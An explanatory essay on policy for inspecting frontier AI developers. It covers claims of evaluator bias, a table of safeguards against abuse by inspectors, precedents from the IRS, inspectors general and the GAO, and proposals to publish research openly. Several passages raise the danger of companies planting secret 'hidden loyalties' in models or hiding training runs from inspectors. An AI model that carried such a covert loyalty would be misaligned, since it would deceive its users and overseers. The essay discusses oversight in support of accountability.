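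Private evaluators also face accusations of bias. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider them too close to the companies. Critics also object to the evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into AI safety. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replies that it takes no funding from the leading companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that METR receives free computing credits from the companies whose models it tests.

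These links should be disclosed, but giving the job to the government wouldn't remove them. Very few people understand frontier training, and CAISI has recruited from the same small group, including Christiano.

Hatheway is sceptical of both arrangements. In May 2026, when the White House was considering having intelligence officials oversee model reviews, she argued that a review designed with the industry would be no more independent than leaving decisions to chief executives. She would prefer a network of university and nonprofit institutes with their own computers and stable funding, which would publish their methods and results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for private auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information, including how a company uses its models internally. Fortune (2026) published an argument that the proposed FRONTIER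 Act would make independent verification a profession of its own, much like financial auditing, and that insurers could then rely on its findings.

The administration may choan industry-run body instead of a governmental or independent one. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Jay Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have one, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair. Such a body could hire experts at industry salaries and would make inspectors somewhat more independent of the White House. But the companies would pay for their own inspection, and small competitors might fear that the largest members would write the rules.

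### Safeguards compared

Each of the usual safeguards would stop some abuses and miss others.

| Safeguard | Abuse it would mainly prevent | What it would miss | Cost in secrecy or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access, with a log of every search | Tampering with models, browsing through employees' messages | Misuse of what inspectors properly learn | Almost no delay, but the log shows what inspectors suspect |
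| Narrow written mandate | Different demands on different companies, searches for leverage | Officials who ignore it | Inspectors may have to leave other problems alone |
| Teams from several agencies | One agency's favouritism | Pressure from the president, whom all the agencies serve | More people know the secrets, and decisions take longer |
| Inspectors general | Leaks and rule-breaking by staff | Abuse that the president supports | Reviews take months |
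| Reports to Congress | Secret changes of policy | Abuse that the majority party tolerates | More chances of a leak |
| Courts | Penalties that harm a company | Favours that a company accepts | Weeks for an emergency order, months for a judgment |
| Parallel private auditors | Suppressed or slanted findings | Evidence the company withholds from them | A second group of people with access |
| Whistleblower channels | Improper orders that staff know about | Abuse that staff don't recognise | Disputes over who may see classified complaints |
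| Wide publication of research | Hidden loyalties, leaks to a favoured company | Projects outside the published work | Competitors and foreign states get the methods |

A log of inspectors' searches would be easy to keep and would probably deter the crudest surveillance, since a search for the names of people who signed a petition would stand out among searches about chips. A company that could read the log in real time would learn where inspectors were looking, so a court or an outside auditor could hold it and give the company a copy after, say, 90 days.

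The mandate could limit inspectors to checking a company's list of runs and its chip-hour account. It could also forbid them to pass anything to officials who buy AI, enforce antitrust law or handle visas. It would need exceptions for serious crimes and immediate danger, and a determined official would try to stretch them. A mandate this narrow wouldn't let inspectors look for hidden loyalties, so someone else would have to do that.

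American tax law offers a good precedent for keeping the White House out of individual cases. President Nixon's aides wanted the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to investigate people on a list of his political enemies. Congress responded in 1976 by making tax returns confidential and requiring the president to personally sign any request to see one. Since 1998 it has also been a crime for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general.

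An inspection law could copy this almost word for word, with AI companies in place of taxpayers. The White House's Super Intelligence Force could then receive general findings but couldn't choose which companies to inspect. This would cause some delay when the White House had an urgent and genuine tip about one company.

Inspectors general are a weaker protection than they once seemed. They investigate misconduct inside their own agencies and can usually read classified files. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

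Whistleblower channels can fail in a similar way. In 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the intelligence agencies' inspector general judged it urgent and credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress for about three weeks past the legal deadline. The Director of National Intelligence now chairs the AI task force, so inspectors and company employees would need a way to reach Congress that doesn't go through him.

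Courts work best for a company willing to sue. Anthropic got a preliminary order against the government within a month and a final judgment after six months. Few smaller companies could have survived the wait. Courts are much less useful against a quiet bargain in which a company adjusts its model in return for a contract, because neither side will sue. A member of the public who suspected the bargain would have the same trouble as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, who couldn't show that a particular official was responsible for what had happened to them.

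The Foundation for American Innovation would fill that gap with a tester outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose head serves a 15-year term and can't be removed by the president. The tester would examine both the models that government offices use and the commercial versions, report to Congress, and publish what it could. The foundation thinks companies might welcome this, because a company under pressure to plant a loyalty in its model could truthfully answer that the tester would find it.

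Inspection by the GAO is the most convincing remedy for hidden loyalties, because the inspectors would have a reason to look for them. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so the GAO could report a forbidden training run but couldn't order a company to stop it. The GAO would also need money for expensive staff. Transformer reports that lawmakers who tried to authorise more money for CAISI this summer ran into a House rule that limits such increases.

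Congress would also need a body to receive the findings. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a single committee with members from both chambers. If its staff had security clearances, the committee could read the classified parts of an inspection report that CAISI or a private auditor couldn't publish.

Private auditors would be most useful if they checked the same numbers as the government. If both received a company's account of its chip-hours, and the government reported that 1% of the hours were unexplained while the auditor reported 8%, someone would have to explain the difference. This works only if both may publish the unexplained percentage, which reveals very little about how a company trains its models.

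### Publishing the research instead

Cotra's essay considers a more radical answer. It responds to *Plan A*, under which the United States and China would let each other see all AI research. Roughly, everyone could see anything that any company's researchers can see, such as training code or model designs. Anyone could also run the same experiments as those researchers. Companies would still protect their models' weights and their customers' data.

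Cotra finds this very attractive. Outside scientists wouldn't have to guess in advance which facts would matter, and they could discuss what they found with anyone. Checking whether a company was following a rule would become almost trivial, because researchers at rival companies, who know best what to look for, could point out violations. A company would also find it much harder to plant a secret loyalty.

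Publishing the research would also remove much of the political danger. An official can't leak a training method to a favoured company if everyone already has it, and the White House can't suppress a finding that outside researchers can reproduce. Employees' messages could stay private, since outsiders would have the research itself.

Cotra acknowledges that the drawbacks are enormous. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Small groups would also learn how to train strong models cheaply, which would make it harder to track who was training what. Cotra expects that the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, which would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

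Companies could publish some of this information without revealing everything, for example by listing completed runs after a six-month delay, with the compute each one used and a general description of its data. Outsiders could compare the list with what inspectors had reported at the time, and an administration that had hidden a run for a friendly company would risk exposure. But a company willing to hide a run from inspectors would also leave it off the published list, so someone would still have to count the chips.
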